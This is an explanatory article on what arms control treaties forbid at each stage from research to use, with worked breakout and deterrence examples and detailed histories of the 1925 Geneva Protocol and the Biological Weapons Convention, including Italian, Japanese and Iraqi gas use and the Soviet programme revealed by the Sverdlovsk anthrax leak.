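# What Arms Control Treaties Prohibit: Bans on Development, Possession, Deployment and Use

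## What a weapons treaty can forbid, from research to use

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit what they may do with weapons. Some treaties abolish a weapon, some cap the number each party may hold, and some forbid only using it or putting it in certain places. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, apply the term to any agreement that controls the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons, particular weapon features or delivery systems. Such agreements go back at least to 1675, when the Strasbourg Agreement banned poisoned bullets, and states have since made them on gas, germs, nuclear arms, missiles, landmines and lasers. Scharre and Lamberth surveyed the older cases to consider whether states could also limit military uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

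A treaty's drafters must decide at which stage of a weapon's life the prohibition begins, and states have chosen two different stages for germ weapons. In the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), known as the Geneva Protocol, they agreed not to use gas or bacteria in war. The Protocol belongs to the laws of war, and Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it did not itself restrict acquiring or stockpiling either weapon. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). A government that stockpiled anthrax bombs but never used them would therefore comply with the Protocol while violating the Convention.

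### The stages, and what an outsider can see

A weapon begins as research that might or might not serve a military end. Outsiders see little of this research beyond published papers, budgets and perhaps the names of the people a laboratory hires. The work they do see is often dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. A team studying how a disease spreads may be working on a vaccine or a weapon, and the two projects can look alike for a long time.

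Development turns research into a working weapon, and includes design and testing. Treaties differ on where it begins. Design work is done out of sight, on paper and computers, but some weapons tests are easier to detect. A long-range missile has to be flown, and an underground nuclear explosion registers on seismometers in other countries. Testing a germ weapon in a sealed chamber produces no such signal.

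How easily other states can observe production depends on the weapon. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of navies but had no provision for verifying compliance, perhaps because, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest, its parties assumed they could observe the building of capital ships by their own means. Scharre and Lamberth count chemical and nuclear weapons among those that a state can develop in secret. Possession (having a weapon, whether by making, buying, stockpiling or retaining it) may be the hardest stage to observe, because a weapon can sit in storage without any visible activity. Transfer to another state at least involves a second party and usually a shipment, though a design sent as a computer file leaves much less of a trace.

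Deployment means placing a weapon where it is ready for use. Outsiders have a better chance of detecting violations at this stage, since weapons in position often need launchers, bases, ships or orbits. The United States backed a 1963 UN resolution against weapons of mass destruction in space although it contained no means of verification. American officials judged that U.S. tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit, according to the negotiating history in the U.S. Department of State's page on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. However, it is harder to tell what an object carries than to detect it. Several Cold War treaties therefore limited whole classes of missiles, including conventional ones, although the concern was nuclear warheads. A limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have restricted the parties less but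 been harder to verify.

Use means employing a weapon against an adversary. It is normally obvious to the victims, but evidence at this stage comes too late to protect them.

Weapons activity therefore does not become steadily easier to see as it moves from research to use. A missile test, for example, can be easier to see than the stockpile that follows it. Weapons that depend on software can be hard to tell apart even in service, since a "smart" bomb and a "dumb" one may look the same from outside. Scharre and Lamberth consider this one of the main obstacles to arms control for AI.

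### What each treaty forbids

Scharre and Lamberth arrange arms control along this life cycle. Non-proliferation agreements try to keep states from getting the underlying technology. Bans allow access to the technology but prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling the weapon. Arms-limitation treaties permit production but cap the numbers that states may hold in peacetime. Rules on use restrict or forbid using the weapon in war. The scheme is useful, but it has no obvious place for treaties that keep weapons out of a location, such as the seabed, without limiting stocks on land. Scharre and Lamberth label these "banned deployment" in their list of historical cases.

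The table below shows which activities each of the main treaties forbids. The entries for the Geneva Protocol, the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty follow the treaties' own articles, and those for the Biological Weapons Convention follow UNODA's summary. The remaining rows are based on Scharre and Lamberth's 2022 classification and the treaties' official titles. That classification describes each treaty in a short phrase, so an empty cell in those rows means only that the activity is not the treaty's main prohibition. Lesser clauses may still forbid it.

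| Treaty | Develop or test | Make, hold or transfer | Place or deploy | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | | | | Gas and bacteriological weapons, in war between parties |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | | Military bases, fortifications and manoeuvres in Antarctica | Any non-peaceful use of Antarctica |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies | | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or otherwise stationed in space; bases on celestial bodies | Any non-peaceful use of the Moon and other celestial bodies |
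| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by parties other than the five recognised nuclear powers | | |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | | | Weapons of mass destruction on the seabed | |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development | Production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer | | |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | | | Limits on missile defences | |
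| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | | Possession of intermediate-range missiles | | |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development | Production and stockpiling | | Chemical weapons |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Protocols II (1980) and IV (1995) | | | | Restrictions on landmines; ban on lasers intended to blind permanently |
| Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Nuclear tests | | | |
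| Mine Ban (Ottawa) Treaty, 1997 | Development | Production, stockpiling and transfer | | Anti-personnel mines |
| New START, in force 2011 | | | Limits on the numbers of US and Russian strategic nuclear arms | |

The entry for the Biological Weapons Convention does not list use as banned, although Scharre and Lamberth do. Article I, as UNODA summarises it, does not mention use, and the Convention supplements the Geneva Protocol, which already banned it. The same row is blank under deployment, but this leaves no loophole, because a state cannot deploy weapons it may not possess. A ban on deployment, however, does not always rule out use. The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but it does not stop a state from launching a nuclear-armed ballistic missile that passes through space on its way to a target, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*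 explains.

Rules on use also come from an older branch of law, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Fidler (2004), in *International Law and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, distinguishes it from arms control treaties, which directly regulate the development of weapons, as humanitarian law does not. By his account, arms control grew out of the humanitarian rules against needless suffering and became a distinct field when states began to write rules that apply before a war begins. By this distinction, the Geneva Protocol belongs to humanitarian law, although most histories of arms control include it.

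### Verification, compliance and breakout

Compliance means keeping the treaty, and verification is how the other parties gather and judge evidence of whether a state has done so. A state may comply for decades with a treaty that nobody can check, or break one with excellent inspections and be caught. Compliance is seldom perfect. Scharre and Lamberth rate the bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful agreements on record, and both have had violators.

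Evidence of compliance can come from inspectors on the ground. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) gives observers from its consultative parties complete freedom of access to every part of the continent at any time. Evidence can also come from national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring tools, chiefly satellites and other remote sensors, used without entering another state's territory. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements of the 1970s and the ABM Treaty relied on these. Inspection reveals more than remote monitoring, but it also exposes military secrets to a rival, which is one reason states resist it.

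Verification matters because of breakout, the abandoning of a limit, openly or in secret, fast enough to gain a military advantage before others can respond. Breakout time runs from the decision to abandon the limit to the moment when the state has the forbidden capability. Nuclear analysts estimate it for real programmes, but the logic is general. A ban protects its parties when

breakout time > time to detect the violation + time to respond.

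Both times on the right should be interpreted broadly. Detection time runs until a government believes the evidence, which may take longer than collecting it. Response time includes the political decision to act as well as the act itself, whether that is rearming, building a defence or forcing the violator to stop.

Suppose two countries, Arvia and Belland, have agreed to scrap a certain missile and the factories that make it. If Arvia cheated, it would need 12 months to build and field 50 missiles. Belland's satellites would reveal the rebuilt factory after 4 months, and Belland would need another 5 months to have missiles of its own. Belland would therefore have its missiles three months before Arvia finished, so Arvia would have little to gain by cheating.

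If the treaty instead forbids only deployment, each side may keep missiles in storage, and Arvia can deploy its missiles in 2 months. Belland detects this sooner, after half a month, because moving launchers are easier to spot than work inside a factory. If Belland destroyed its own stock out of goodwill, it still needs 5 months to respond, so the ban no longer protects it, because its total of 5.5 months exceeds Arvia's 2. If Belland kept a stock, it can respond in 1 month, and its total of 1.5 months is again less than 2. A treaty that allows possession shortens both the breakout and the response, so its safety depends on both sides staying armed, even though it is a disarmament measure.

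In practice nobody knows the detection time in advance. Suppose Belland has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the factory in any given month, independently of earlier months. Under the ban on possession, it has to notice within the first 7 months (12 minus the 5 it needs to respond). The chance of this is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79 per cent. If inspectors raised the monthly chance to 40 per cent, the figure would be about 97 per cent. Under the ban on deployment, with stocks on both sides, Belland has only one month to notice. An early ban can therefore work with mediocre monitoring if it leaves enough time for detection, but a late ban needs monitoring that is nearly certain and very quick.

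A ban on use alone leaves no time to detect a breakout and respond, because the forbidden capability is already in the arsenal. The parties rely instead on the threat of retaliation in kind, and Scharre and Lamberth think this fear restrains armies in the heat of war more than international disapproval does. Other kinds of ban come close to the same problem when a permitted system and a banned one differ only in their code. A state could let the inspectors in, wait for them to leave and install an update, so the breakout time would be however long the update takes.

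### Whom the rule binds

A treaty binds the states that join it, while customary international law, formed by general practice that states accept as law, also binds states that never signed a treaty. The parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, 146 as of 1 April 2025 by Zanders's count, agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Its drafters also had the wider reach of custom in mind, since the preamble states the aim of a prohibition "universally accepted as a part of International Law". Which bans have become custom, and how, depends a good deal on the stage they forbid. Any party may withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty by written notice, which takes effect after one year, but a state cannot withdraw from a customary rule this way. The year of notice also gives the other parties time to respond, provided that the departing state keeps to the treaty until the year ends.

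Scharre and Lamberth find that whether an arms control agreement is legally binding has little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, and they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which restricts exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons. Legal form does at least settle which states others can accuse of breaking a rule and whose conduct a government must answer for. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, for example, makes states responsible for what private bodies, including companies, do in space and requires states to authorise and supervise them.

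### Earlier or later

In the cases Scharre and Lamberth compiled, complete bans have mostly outlasted rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Limits on submarine warfare and on the bombing of cities collapsed under the pressure of war, while bans on blinding lasers and exploding bullets largely held. These cases give only limited support for banning a whole weapon early because, as Scharre and Lamberth observe, many of the successful bans concern weapons that were not especially effective, and states may have accepted them because they were giving up little. Complicated limits have also worked, notably between the United States and the Soviet Union, where only two parties had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime.

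A ban on developing or possessing a weapon gives other states more time to respond to a violation, because the violator has more steps to complete before it can use the weapon. But the ban must cover laboratories and factories, where evidence of a violation is faint and much of the work is legitimate. A ban on deployment or use is easier to monitor and doesn't interfere with civilian work, but it leaves weapons available to any state that changes its mind.

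## The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned only use

Gas killed more than 100,000 people in the First World War and caused over a million casualties, according to a commentary on the Protocol published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The states that had fought kept their chemical weapons programmes after 1918, and the diplomats who met in Geneva in 1925 did not try to end them. Five years of argument had persuaded most governments that they could not police any stage before use.

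### Why the negotiators stopped at use

In July 1920 Britain asked the League of Nations, the international body founded after the war to keep the peace, to consider gas warfare. The League's Council passed the question to its Permanent Armaments Commission, which was made up entirely of military officers. They called gas cruel, but no crueller than other common methods of warfare if armies used it only against combatants, and said that using it against civilians would be "barbarous and inexcusable". Zanders reports that they also held that limiting production in peacetime would not restrict use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The Council knew that the press was following the matter, so it condemned poison gas anyway and asked the Commission to study how to control production.

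The officers' own president admitted to the Council that gas could not be confined to a well-defined area, so a rule that allowed it against soldiers would not protect nearby civilians. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, pointed out this contradiction in 1921. He proposed that scientists publish their research on war gases, because an army would gain little from a weapon that every other country understood. The League's advisers on intellectual cooperation could not suggest any way to persuade scientists to do this.

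The military case against a ban was clearer at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan gave the question of gas to a small sub-committee, which reported on 6 January 1922. It argued that no nation would dare rely on an agreement that an unscrupulous enemy might break against an unprepared army. Because high explosives also give off poisonous gases, each side would find gassed men after the first battle and might wrongly suspect a violation. Research into new gases could not be "prohibited, restricted, or supervised". Several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses, and most members thought even a limit on quantities impracticable. They thought the only workable rule was to forbid gas against cities and other large groups of non-combatants, with no limit on its use against enemy forces.

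This view was less eccentric in 1922 than it may seem now. By 1918 battlefield commanders were allowed to fire gas shells without asking their superiors, and soldiers had come to regard gas as one hardship among many. Defenders of gas argued that it was more humane than shrapnel, citing British figures that 6,062 of 180,983 gassed soldiers, or 3.3 per cent, had died. Documents declassified much later showed that the statistics left out whole categories of casualties.

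The American delegation overrode the sub-committee, including the delegation's own experts. President Harding had appointed an advisory committee to represent prominent American organisations, and the chairman read its report to the delegates. It recommended abolishing chemical warfare and classing it with poisoning wells and spreading disease. Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, turned this into a resolution that banned the use of gas in war against anyone, soldiers included, and the other four powers accepted it. The resolution did not restrict research or manufacture, so the Americans could reject the sub-committee's conclusion about troops without answering its arguments about laboratories and factories.

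Governments did not expect the 1922 ban on gas to make them safe. The Spectator (1922) reported Arthur Balfour's reminder that the resolution only restated the law of 1914, which Germany had broken in 1915 with nearly disastrous results for the Allies. States would therefore still have to guard against an unscrupulous enemy. A speaker in the Evening Post's *Ban on War Gas Opposed* (1922) went further and said that an unenforceable ban favoured belligerents who acted in bad faith. The 1922 treaty never entered into force because France objected to its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it.

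The next attempt began at a League conference on the arms traffic, which opened in Geneva on 4 May 1925, where the American congressman Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), published on Zanders's website The Trench, describes how a committee examined the idea. Scientists had advised the League that all the materials needed to make such gases were in everyday industrial use. One of them, Professor Zanetti of Columbia University, thought that chemical factories could switch to weapons "almost overnight". An export ban would also have favoured countries with a chemical industry, which could arm themselves while countries without one could not buy the means to retaliate. The conference's lawyers could not agree that international law already prohibited gas warfare, which left little basis for prohibiting the trade.

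The committee recommended holding a special conference later. Switzerland wanted an immediate statement, and on 5 June Burton suggested that the delegates take the gas article from the Washington treaty and open it to all states. He added that President Coolidge was ready to call his own conference if this one could not act. Three days later General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland noticed that the draft omitted germ warfare, which his delegation had asked to include. He told the delegates that germs could be made cheaply and in complete secrecy, and that one man with a small container of them could do incalculable harm. Burton accepted the amendment immediately, and delegates signed the Protocol on 17 June.

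A ban on use avoided the problems that had defeated the other proposals. Nobody had to distinguish weapons from dyes and medicines, and the rule applied equally to countries with and without a chemical industry. The conference also had no authority to negotiate disarmament. Zanders explains that delegates expected a later disarmament conference to take up production, which is why they called their document a protocol rather than a treaty.

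### What the parties promised

The operative part of the Protocol is a single sentence. The parties accept the existing prohibition on using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar materials in war, extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare", and "agree to be bound as between themselves". The Protocol does not define its terms or provide for inspections, penalties or a body to hear complaints.

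The words "as between themselves" make the Protocol a contract among its members. Zanders concludes that if one party uses gas, its victim may reply with gas, and that the promise does not protect colonies, rebel movements or states that never joined. The exclusion of colonies and rebels mattered in 1925, when Spain was using gas against Berber rebels in Morocco and French aircraft had dropped mustard agent near Fez.

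Many governments made these limits explicit through reservations, which are statements that limit the obligations a state accepts on joining a treaty. France set the pattern when it ratified in 1926. It considered itself bound only towards other parties, and no longer bound towards any enemy whose armed forces or allies did not observe the Protocol. Under the second condition, a gas attack by a small ally could release France from its promise to a larger enemy that had not used gas. The NTI commentary lists more than thirty governments that kept some right of retaliation. The Netherlands and the United States kept it only for chemical weapons and promised never to use germ weapons against a party. Germany, Switzerland and Mexico joined without reservations.

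The commentary attributes the change from a ban on use to a ban on first use mainly to these reservations. In Zanders's view, the protocol's contractual wording already limited the ban to first use, and the reservations underlined this. The difference matters for a country like Germany, which never reserved the right to reply in kind but on Zanders's reading could still do so.

The scope of the ban was also unclear. When the United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, it argued that the Protocol did not cover non-toxic gases or plant killers. In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that the use of any chemical agent in war was contrary to international law. Britain had said in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas, but in 1970 it exempted CS, the agent American forces were using, on the grounds that it was harmless compared with older tear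 gases. The dispute delayed American ratification until 1975, 50 years after Burton proposed the text. The Senate had not voted on the Protocol in the 1920s because the army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied against it. President Ford eventually renounced the first use of herbicides and riot-control agents as national policy, with exceptions such as rescuing downed pilots, and the Senate agreed not to dispute his reading of the treaty.

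### Why the promise keeps stockpiles in being

Suppose that Arvia and Belland, the two imaginary countries of the missile example, have both joined the Protocol with the French reservations. Neither may use gas first, but if Arvia does, Belland may respond with gas. This permission is useless unless Belland already has gas, because building factories and filling shells would take months. So Belland makes gas in peacetime, trains its crews and stores shells within reach of the front, all of which the Protocol allows. Arvia sees the shells or suspects that they exist. It cannot tell whether Belland plans to retaliate with them or to strike first, because the shells are the same in either case. So Arvia builds a stockpile too.

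A simple inequality shows why neither country can safely stop. Using gas first pays for Arvia if

G > p × L + C

where G is the military gain, p the probability that Belland replies with gas, L the damage the reply would do, and C every other cost, such as sanctions or the loss of allies. Suppose G is 10, L is 40 and C is 2. Gas pays only if p is below 20 per cent, so a well-armed Belland is fairly safe. If Belland scraps its stock as a gesture of peace, p falls to zero and only C protects it, and a cost of 2 will not deter a gain of 10. A party that disarms alone therefore makes a violation against itself more attractive, unless the other costs are high.

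The numbers are invented, but governments reasoned much this way. The Turkish delegate in 1925 said that if some states prepared for gas warfare in peacetime, others would have to import the means, and that a victim should have the right to use gas freely in its own defence. The Trench adds that several European governments thought helping smaller countries acquire gas was good for their own security, because they feared one side's monopoly more than the weapon's spread. The share of independent states with an offensive chemical programme was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War, fourteen years after the signing.

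### Ethiopia and China

Italy, a party to the Protocol since 1928, invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and Ethiopia joined the Protocol within days. From December, Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas bombs on Ethiopian troops, and they later sprayed the agent, contaminating villages, pasture and water. One widely repeated estimate is about 15,000 gas casualties, although nobody made a reliable count. Italy defended the attacks as reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities against prisoners. It could not claim to be retaliating for gas attacks, because Ethiopia had no gas.

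The League had already imposed economic sanctions in November 1935 because of the invasion, but these did not cover oil, and it added none for the use of gas. Emperor Haile Selassie described the gas attacks to the League's Assembly on 30 June 1936, and within days the Assembly voted to end the sanctions.

Japan used gas in China from 1937 to 1945. It had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so the Protocol did not bind it during the war. By rough Chinese tallies, there were about 2,000 attacks and tens of thousands of casualties. In May 1938 the League's Council recalled that international law condemned the use of toxic gas, but took no further action. Japanese units also spread plague among Chinese civilians. Zanders writes that no party has ever broken the Protocol's ban on germ warfare, which is true only because Japan was not a party at the time.

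Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind, and the other consequences of using the banned weapons were too small to restrain the attackers.

### Restraint in Europe

The main European armies had gas throughout the Second World War but used it against each other only in a few local incidents. German authorities murdered people with gas on a vast scale in extermination camps, but the Protocol concerned methods of warfare between its parties. Stocks were large and close to the fighting. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari, in southern Italy, that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs for possible retaliation. More than 600 people needed hospital treatment for mustard exposure, and over 80 of them died.

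Fear of retaliation is the most obvious explanation for the restraint. In 1942 Churchill warned Germany that Britain would answer a gas attack on the Soviet Union as if it were an attack on Britain, and Roosevelt gave Japan a similar warning about China. Germany had a large stock of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but it was deterred partly because its advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too. Japan's conduct also fits the explanation, since it used gas repeatedly against China and almost never against the Americans. But fear of retaliation does not explain American restraint in 1945, when Japan could barely have retaliated and the United States was not a party to the Protocol.

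Most armies also had too little gas in 1939 and 1940 for a long campaign. Persistent gas was a poor fit for the fast German advances of those years because it contaminates ground that an attacker must then cross. German supply columns depended heavily on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. These problems may be enough to explain the first years, but they explain much less about 1944, when both sides had factories, stocks and aircraft.

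The effect of the moral norm is harder to judge. Roosevelt said in June 1943 that civilised opinion had outlawed these weapons. However, British commanders had planned in 1940 to spray mustard on the beaches if Germany invaded, and in July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded calculation about using gas on Germany. They advised against it mainly on practical grounds. The norm had not stopped the British government from considering gas, but it probably helped indirectly. In 1918 a field commander could order gas shells, whereas in the Second World War heads of government made the decision. Officers who did not expect permission had less reason to plan around gas, so the norm may have caused some of the unreadiness.

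Fear of retaliation best explains which countries suffered gas attacks. If that is right, the Protocol worked between the major powers largely because they had kept the weapons it allowed them to possess.

### Iraq, Iran and the UN investigators

Iraq began using mustard against Iranian troops on a large scale in 1983 and added tabun in 1984, the first confirmed use of a nerve agent in battle. Both countries were parties to the Protocol. Iraq had reserved the right to retaliate, but Iran had not attacked it with gas. Iraq later declared to UN inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard, 140 tonnes of tabun and more than 600 tonnes of sarin before the war ended in 1988. Iran suffered tens of thousands of casualties. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja, inside Iraq, with chemical weapons and killed several thousand people, most of them civilians.

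The international response was slow. In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent specialists to Iran. They confirmed that Iranian soldiers had been exposed to mustard and tabun. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not name Iraq until 1986, and it never imposed sanctions over the gas attacks. Iran had little ability to retaliate in kind for most of the war, and it is disputed whether it ever used gas itself.

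The 1925 Protocol included no procedure for investigating alleged use, and the Iran-Iraq War led the UN to create one. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use brought to him by any member state, and the Security Council endorsed this role in 1988. Under what is now called the Secretary-General's Mechanism, he can send experts to collect samples, examine patients and interview witnesses. Zanders identifies the Protocol as the Mechanism's legal foundation, because investigators need an agreed rule to judge the facts against. The Mechanism covers only alleged use, so it has no role when a state is only stockpiling weapons.

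In January 1989 a conference in Paris reaffirmed the Protocol and urged the remaining states to join, according to NTI's web page *Geneva Protocol*. Zanders adds that an understanding emerged afterwards that the ban also covers internal wars, which the original contract between states did not clearly cover.

### Failure or foundation

Most lawyers now regard the Protocol's rule as customary law. Many governments have withdrawn their reservations since the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions took effect, but NTI lists 23 that still have them, including China, India and the United States. Of these, only Israel and North Korea remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other 21 have in practice lost the right to reply with gas, because the Convention forbids chemical weapons even in retaliation. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court uses the Protocol's language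 to make the use of chemical weapons a war crime. Violations have continued, and Zanders counts among them Syria's attacks on its own population between 2013 and 2018 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Italy and Iraq violated the Protocol by using gas against victims who could not retaliate in kind, and neither was punished much for the gas itself. The great powers observed the ban with one another, in large part because they feared retaliation.

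Zanders disagrees on two grounds, one of them political. He argues that once governments had announced that they would not use gas or germs first, they found it harder to justify spending on these weapons, which became marginal in military planning. But there were a record number of chemical programmes on the eve of the Second World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union each went on to stockpile tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons during the Cold War, so the effect, if real, took decades to appear.

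His legal argument is stronger. The delegates of 1925 had found that they could not regulate trade or production while gas warfare was arguably lawful, because they had no basis for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate uses of a chemical. Once the Protocol outlawed use, League committees could work out a test, later known as the General Purpose Criterion, under which a toxic substance counts as a weapon according to the purpose for which someone holds it. The Trench traces the first complete version to the draft treaty considered at the disarmament conference of 1932–34. That conference failed, but drafters later built the same test into the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then the Chemical Weapons Convention.

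## The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned possession without inspections

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. His advisers thought germs were slow, unpredictable and added little to a nuclear arsenal, and they worried that the American programme was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Britain had already proposed a treaty on germ weapons alone, because talks that also covered gas were making no progress. The Soviet Union accepted this in 1971. The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to prohibit a whole class of weapons (The Trench, *A Middle East Zone Free from Non-conventional Weapons (2)*).

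The convention does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, and the United States had already given up its own biological weapons without assurances from anyone, so it had little reason to insist. A government that suspects a violation can consult the other parties under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action. No government used Article VI until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation.

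### What Article I forbids

Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological weapons. The ban covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins (poisons that organisms produce) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. It also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use these agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. A state that inherits a stock from a previous government breaks the rule by keeping it. Article II gave the parties nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use, and Article III forbids passing them to anyone else.

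Because the promise holds in any circumstances, a country attacked with biological weapons may not use them in return. Many governments had reserved the right to do so when they joined the Geneva Protocol.

Article I does not mention research. Britain's draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but the earliest stage the final text bans is development, and it does not define where development starts. Suppose a scientist measures how many inhaled spores it takes to infect a monkey. A vaccine team needs this number to design its trials, and a weapons team needs it to decide how much agent to put in a bomb. The experiment is the same in both cases, so it is hard to say when it becomes part of developing a weapon.

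Article I does not mention use, although the British draft did. The Trench explains that the negotiators had separated biological weapons from chemical weapons and did not want to undermine the Geneva Protocol, which covered both. The omission left it unclear whether states that had joined the Convention but not the Protocol were barred from using biological weapons. Before the Fourth Review Conference, in 1996, Iran proposed adding the word "use" to the title and to Article I. An amendment binds only the states that accept it, so this could have left the parties with different obligations. The conference instead declared by consensus that using biological agents for anything other than peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation" of Article I. Such a shared reading carries legal weight in interpreting the treaty and does not need ratification.

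### Types and quantities

The words "types and in quantities" make the definition depend on purpose, an approach that the League of Nations' committees had worked out after 1925. A flask of anthrax bacteria is lawful in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons programme. A list of forbidden organisms would soon have gone out of date. Biologists first spliced genes from different organisms in the early 1970s, and Article I already covered whatever they might make.

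The disadvantage is that outsiders must judge intent. A vaccine manufacturer and a weapons laboratory may both grow dangerous bacteria in fermenters, concentrate and dry them, and expose animals to them in sealed chambers. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists have come to believe that true verification may be impossible for this reason.

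Some arithmetic shows how little the equipment reveals. Suppose that Belland's analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain laboratory in Arvia makes weapons. They then learn that it has fermenters, drying machines and high-containment rooms. If 90 per cent of weapons laboratories have this equipment, and so do 80 per cent of lawful laboratories of the same kind, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the evidence = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.90 / 0.80) ≈ 0.059,

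or a probability of about 5.6 per cent. The analysts have learned almost nothing. Suppose they then find purchase records showing that the laboratory bought a hundred times more growth medium, the nutrient mixture that bacteria feed on, than its vaccine output requires. If half of weapons laboratories would do this and only one in a hundred lawful ones, the odds rise fiftyfold and the probability is about 75 per cent.

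After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors caught Iraq by checking its imports of growth medium. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988, when its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, and some 17 tonnes were missing. Faced with these figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. This took the inspectors four years, even though they had far greater powers than any arms control treaty provides.

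Defensive work is harder to judge, because testing masks and vaccines may require small amounts of the agent itself. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to see how well they worked. The Pentagon had also assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts, to learn how easily terrorists or a small state could do so, and had used it to make harmless bacteria. American officials said all of this was defensive. Critics replied that Article I has no exemption for copies of delivery devices made for peaceful purposes. The officials' best answer was that a copy built for testing is not "designed" for hostile purposes, but a government with worse intentions could give the same answer.

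### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States were the Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. The Soviet Union had made germ weapons for decades, and it expanded its programme after signing the Convention. In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, which presented itself as a maker of drugs and vaccines and did make some. By common estimates, around 60,000 people worked on biological weapons at the programme's peak in the late 1980s, including those in military laboratories. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and bred bacterial strains that resisted antibiotics.

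The programme relied heavily on factories that could start production quickly in a war. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, had run one at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. He said it could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within several months of an order to mobilise. In peacetime, a visitor would have found a large factory and little or no stock.

The outside world's best evidence came from an accident on 2 April 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), in the Urals, released anthrax spores into the air. Alibek heard that workers had failed to replace a filter. People in the south of the city began to fall ill within days, and the deaths continued for about six weeks.

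The Soviet government blamed meat from infected cattle that people had bought illegally. The United States raised the outbreak in March 1980, during the Convention's first review conference, and Moscow repeated the explanation. It had some basis, since anthrax occurs among livestock in the region. Soviet doctors presented it to American audiences in 1988, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had studied the case, thought it plausible.

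Meselson took a team to the city in 1992, and its findings disproved the official story that bad meat had caused the deaths. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and colleagues identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, from an official list of victims, gravestones, hospital records and interviews with families. They mapped where these people had been during the day on 2 April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the military plant to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Bad meat would not have caused deaths in this pattern. The team estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores, although others have argued for much more.

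Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies after the KGB confiscated hospital records. The disease had attacked the lymph nodes in the victims' chests, as it does when people inhale the spores.

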